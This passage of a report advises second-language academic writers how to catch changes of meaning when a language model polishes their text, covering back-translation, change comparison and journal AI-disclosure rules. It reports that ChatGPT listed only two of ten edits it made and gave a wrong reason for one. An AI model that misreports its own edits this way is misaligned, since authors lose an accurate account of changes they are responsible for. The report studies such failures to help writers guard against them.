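| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3 → 66.9 | 61.6 → 51.5 | 19.8 → 37.9 | 61.5 → 33.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.8 → 73.8 | 62.9 → 53.7 | 36.0 → 42.0 | 53.5 → 46.8 |

Voting raised precision every time, but the models also missed more errors. On CWEB-G, about 60% of the edits kept after voting still had no match in the reference corrections. These are small models, and stronger ones may gain less from voting. The method also suits correction better than polishing, because there are many good ways to make a sentence more fluent and the vote splits among them.

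A vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the outputs share. If a model has a 99% probability of changing "Eventually" to "Ultimately", the wrong word will almost certainly get at least seven of eight votes. If the probability is only 45%, the wrong word gets that many votes about 2% of the time. Otherwise, the draft's "Eventually" stays, and the disagreement between the outputs shows the engineer that the sentence is unclear. Even without special software, a writer can request three versions of an abstract and look closely at the places where the versions differ.

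### Tracked changes and protected details

Whatever writers ask the model to do, they need a complete list of what it changed, and the model's own list may be incomplete or wrong. In one sentence that Lingard and colleagues analysed, ChatGPT made ten edits but listed only two. It omitted the most important edit, which split the sentence in half, and wrongly explained the change from "one's own" to "their own" as a move to gender-neutral language. The 127 edits in their project are therefore only those that the model reported. Newer models may give better lists, but a program that compares the original and rewritten files can find the changes without relying on the model.

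Writers can compare the draft with the rewrite using Microsoft Word's compare function or free tools for plain text. A deleted "may" is easy to miss among a hundred harmless changes, so it helps to go through the comparison once just for small words that affect the meaning of a claim: hedges, "not", "only", "all", "because", "if" and the verbs that express requirements in a standard. A comparison can't reveal a wrong word that was already in the draft, such as "controlled".

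Numbers, terms and citations are easier to protect because a computer can count them. Before editing, the author lists every number with its unit, every technical term that must stay the same and every source. Afterwards, a simple search shows whether each item is still there. For a stricter check, the author can replace each citation with a code such as REF-A, tell the model to leave the codes alone and restore the citations at the end. In LaTeX, each citation is already a command that can serve as this code.

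None of the rewriting experiments tested this procedure, but it is meant to catch losses that occurred in them, such as the citations missing from one of the Ugandan papers. It misses details that survive in the wrong place. In the translation chains that turned a damaged car into a fined bus, the figure of 50,000 remained after 100 rounds. The author should therefore also check that each number and citation still belongs to the same claim.

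### Asking for doubts before the edit

A model that has already written a fluent sentence has hidden the evidence that the draft was unclear. The writer can ask for the doubts first:

> My first language is German. Do not edit this text yet. List every sentence that could mean two different things, and every English word that I may have used with the meaning of a similar German word. Ask me what I meant.

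The evidence for this is indirect. In Su and Cardie's experiment, models recognised most of the ambiguous questions when asked, but seldom pointed out the ambiguity unprompted. A separate request also avoids a problem with August and colleagues' prompt, which buried the question in a long list of tasks.

Naming the writer's first language in the prompt should help with false friends, because it gives a reason to doubt a word that looks correct. Lingard and colleagues let each author do this, but they do not report whether it changed the edits.

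With this method, some queries will probably be pointless, because models can also mistake clear wording for ambiguous wording. A short reply does not prove that the text is clear, because the model can list only the unclear points it detects.

### Translating the result back

Some writers use back-translation without being told to. Kim and colleagues interviewed 15 people, five of whom translated suggestions into their first language to check the meaning. Eleven of the 22 students used the tool's Korean translations for quick checks.

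The best test of the method comes from people who could barely read the text they were judging. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, showed 73 English speakers with little Spanish 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance. Bilingual annotators had judged half of them safe to share and half in need of review. Each participant decided which was which, first without help and then with one of four aids:

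| Aid | Correct decisions | Correct decisions abandoned after seeing the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Possible errors highlighted in the Spanish | 65% | 10% |
| A model's explanation of the quality | 69% | 13% |
| Translation back into English | 72% | 7% |
| Questions answered from both texts | 77% | 8% |

The last column gives the share of all decisions in which the participant switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Guessing would have been right half the time, so back-translation helped, but more than a quarter of the decisions were still wrong. Participants were also better at approving good translations than at catching bad ones, which is what a writer checking for changed meanings needs to do.

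Back-translation can also reassure people without improving their text. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had 52 English speakers produce short messages in Czech or Estonian with machine translation. People who saw only a back-translation rated their confidence at 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.84 for people who saw only highlighted warnings. Native speakers rated the two groups' messages almost equally, at 4.24 and 4.13.

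Second-language writers may do better than these participants because they can read both the English and the back-translation. But they can also misuse back-translation. Ten of the Korean students judged the English by how the Korean sounded, assuming that awkward English would produce awkward Korean. A good translation system often turns clumsy sentences into smooth ones, so back-translation is much less useful for checking how a sentence sounds than for checking what it claims.

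The translation should come from a new session or a different tool. If the draft or the author's explanation is still in the model's context, the model may translate the author's intended meaning instead of the polished sentence. Asking for a literal translation that keeps every expression of doubt also helps.

### A second model or a human editor

Writers can use a second model, in a new session, to compare the draft and the rewrite claim by claim. They can give it both texts and ask for a table that shows each claim as worded in the draft and in the rewrite, and marks any difference in certainty, cause, scope, number or source. The table should include claims that appear in only one of the texts, since a rewrite can add claims as well as lose them.

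The closest tested equivalent is the question table in the study by Ki and colleagues. A Llama model wrote two or three questions about each English source and answered them from both the source and the back-translation. The table marked differing answers in another colour. It gave the highest accuracy of the four aids, but its lead over back-translation was not statistically significant.

The same study suggests that writers should ask a model for evidence rather than a verdict. Participants rated the model's explanations as helpful as the question tables, but the explanations led them away from correct decisions more often. With a table of quotations, an author can see that "may reduce" has become "reduces". With a reply that the meaning is "fully preserved", the author has to trust the model, and automatic judges are not accurate enough for that. A second model may also misread an unclear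 sentence in the same way as the first.

A human editor can ask the writer what an unclear sentence means. Editors are most useful when they work from the original draft, because a rewrite may have removed the awkward wording that would prompt the question. *Style as a Confound* analyses records from an academic editing service that requires its editors to preserve the author's meaning. The service bans AI rewriting and lets editors use AI tools only to catch objective errors, such as wrong punctuation. Authors should ask whether their own service has such a rule, or they may pay for the kind of rewrite they were trying to avoid.

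Human editors make mistakes too, as Harwood's proofreaders did with the two kinds of feedback. An editor who knows no German may also see nothing odd in "controlled". For the few sentences that matter most, a colleague in the author's field who shares the author's first language and knows English well may be a better reader than a professional editor who doesn't share that language.

### Checking the coating report

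The coating report is short enough to show how these checks work together. Suppose the engineer took no precautions when asking a model to polish it and received the version from the beginning of this account, with "controlled", "reduces" and "ultimately".

| Step | What the engineer finds |
|---|---|
| Before polishing, note each claim in German | "Verringert möglicherweise die Korrosion"; "eventuell durch das Zink"; "jede Woche kontrolliert" |
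| Compare the rewrite with the draft | "May" is gone, and the zinc no longer has its own sentence |
| Search for the protected details | "12 steel plates" is still there |
| Translate the rewrite into German in a new session | "Letztlich" stands where the notes have "eventuell" |
| Look up the main verbs in an English-only dictionary | "Control" mainly means to direct or regulate, not to inspect |

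The second sentence might translate as "Die Beschichtung verringert die Korrosion in Meerwasser, ein Effekt, der letztlich auf das Zink zurückgeht". Even without a feel for English, a German speaker can see that "letztlich" has replaced "eventuell" and that "möglicherweise" is missing.

The first sentence would pass the same test, because "controlled" can be translated back as "kontrollierten", the word the engineer had in mind. The last step therefore uses a dictionary with definitions in English. A bilingual one might list "kontrollieren" under "control" and hide the error again.

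The engineer can now repair the text by hand:

> We tested the coating on 12 steel plates and inspected them weekly. The coating may reduce corrosion in sea water. This effect possibly comes from the zinc.

Sending this version back for one more polish would put all three repairs at risk, and the engineer would have to repeat the checks.

### What the remedies cost

For a 5,000-word paper (about 250 sentences), the remedies differ more in how long they take than in how much they cost. The figures below are simple estimates, except for those measured in a source.

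| Remedy | Work for the model | Work for the writer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed edits | One edited text | A few minutes to write the request | Leaves more real errors |
| Batches of 15 sentences | About 17 requests | Copying, or a short script | Less fluent text |
| Voting | Eight edited texts, or 40,000 words | Setting up software | Keeps shared mistakes |
| Tracked changes | None | About 30 minutes to make the comparison, plus the review | Misses errors already in the draft |
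| Protected details | None | Making and checking a list | Misses details that have moved |
| List of doubts | One short reply | Answering the questions | Misses doubts the model doesn't have |
| Back-translation | One translation | At least 20 to 25 minutes to read it | Can hide false friends |
| Comparison by a second model | One table | Checking the marked claims | May repeat a misreading |
| Human editor | None | Answering queries | Fee and waiting time |

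The 30-minute figure comes from August and colleagues, who made their comparisons in Word. Their copyeditor needed about four hours per paper, and editing a paper of this length costs roughly $219 at the rates of the editing company Editage. The other remedies cost little or nothing with an ordinary chat subscription, though voting multiplies the bill for anyone who pays by the word. Only batching makes the editing cheaper, because the instructions don't have to be repeated before every sentence.

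Few authors will do all this for a whole paper. The slow checks are most useful for the abstract and the main claims of the Discussion, where losing a hedge does the most harm. Eight versions of a 250-word abstract total only 2,000 words, and the author can read the abstract's back-translation in about a minute. For the Methods, strict correction and a search for numbers and terms are probably a better use of time.

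Every additional model or translation service also receives a copy of unpublished work, which is a privacy risk. Lingard and colleagues used only paragraphs from introductions and discussions to avoid revealing unpublished data. The academic publisher John Benjamins, in its *AI policy*, tells authors to make sure that their tools are secure and do not use their text for training.

### What journals require

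The editorial *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge and the journal's staff editors, 2 December 2026) explains PLOS's updated AI rules, which are in its *Ethical Publishing Practice* and apply to all its journals. Authors must disclose any use of AI to generate or revise content, except for language improvements, which include correcting spelling and grammar and rephrasing for clarity or conciseness. PLOS doesn't strictly require authors to disclose AI translation but recommends it, partly because an editor who knows about the translation can make sense of odd terminology.

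The exemption is broad, but a change of meaning can put a text outside it. PLOS also requires all statements of results, interpretations, conclusions and limitations to represent the authors' own ideas. If a model adds a limitation while polishing a paragraph, the edit is no longer just a language improvement, and an author who overlooks it has submitted an idea that isn't theirs. If authors use a model unacceptably or without disclosing it, PLOS may investigate, reject the paper or retract it.

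Other publishers exempt different uses of AI from disclosure. John Benjamins permits AI correction of spelling and grammar without disclosure. The JAMA Network's rules of August 2026, as Editage summarises them, exempt standard grammar and spelling checks of text that a person drafted. This exemption is narrower than the PLOS one and may well not cover a chatbot's rewrite. When JAMA requires disclosure, it goes in the Acknowledgment section, according to the medical news site RheumNow.

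Some policies are stricter. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors calls on authors to disclose which AI tool they used and why at any stage, expressly including editing. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal *JCI Insight* now require every published manuscript to include a statement naming the AI tools used and the tasks they were used for, according to *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* introduced a deliberately cautious policy in October 2026. The journal considers it less risky to be too restrictive about AI than too permissive, and expects to revise the policy as opinion settles (BJPS, 2026).

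An author may therefore face a different rule each time they submit a paper to another journal. In *Transparency, accountability, and scholarly integrity*, Silva, Canever and colleagues (2026) review the rules for healthcare publishing and describe them as fragmented and a significant burden on researchers.

Much of that burden falls on second-language writers. *Patterns and Purposes* (2025) attributes 112 (83%) of the 135 declarations of AI use it examined to non-native speakers. This does not show that they use AI more, because native speakers may declare it less. RheumNow reports that disclosure rates are very low and some authors do not disclose their use because they fear biased reviews. PLOS states that disclosure will not count against an article, and Jackson and colleagues write that there should be no penalty for using AI.

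When PLOS requires a disclosure, the disclosure must name the tool, explain how the authors used it and which parts it affected, and describe how they checked the output. An author who has kept the draft, the request and the comparison can write this in two sentences, such as "We used Claude to correct the grammar of the Introduction and Discussion. We compared every change with our draft and translated the result into German to check its meaning." These sentences also state the tool and purpose, which stricter journals ask for.

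PLOS, JAMA, the medical editors' committee and the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* all hold human authors responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, whatever tool they used. John Benjamins holds every listed author responsible for research integrity, plagiarism, privacy and copyright. If one member of a team polishes the final draft with a language model, the others are also responsible for a changed word such as "ultimately", so they should see the comparison of the two versions before the paper is submitted.
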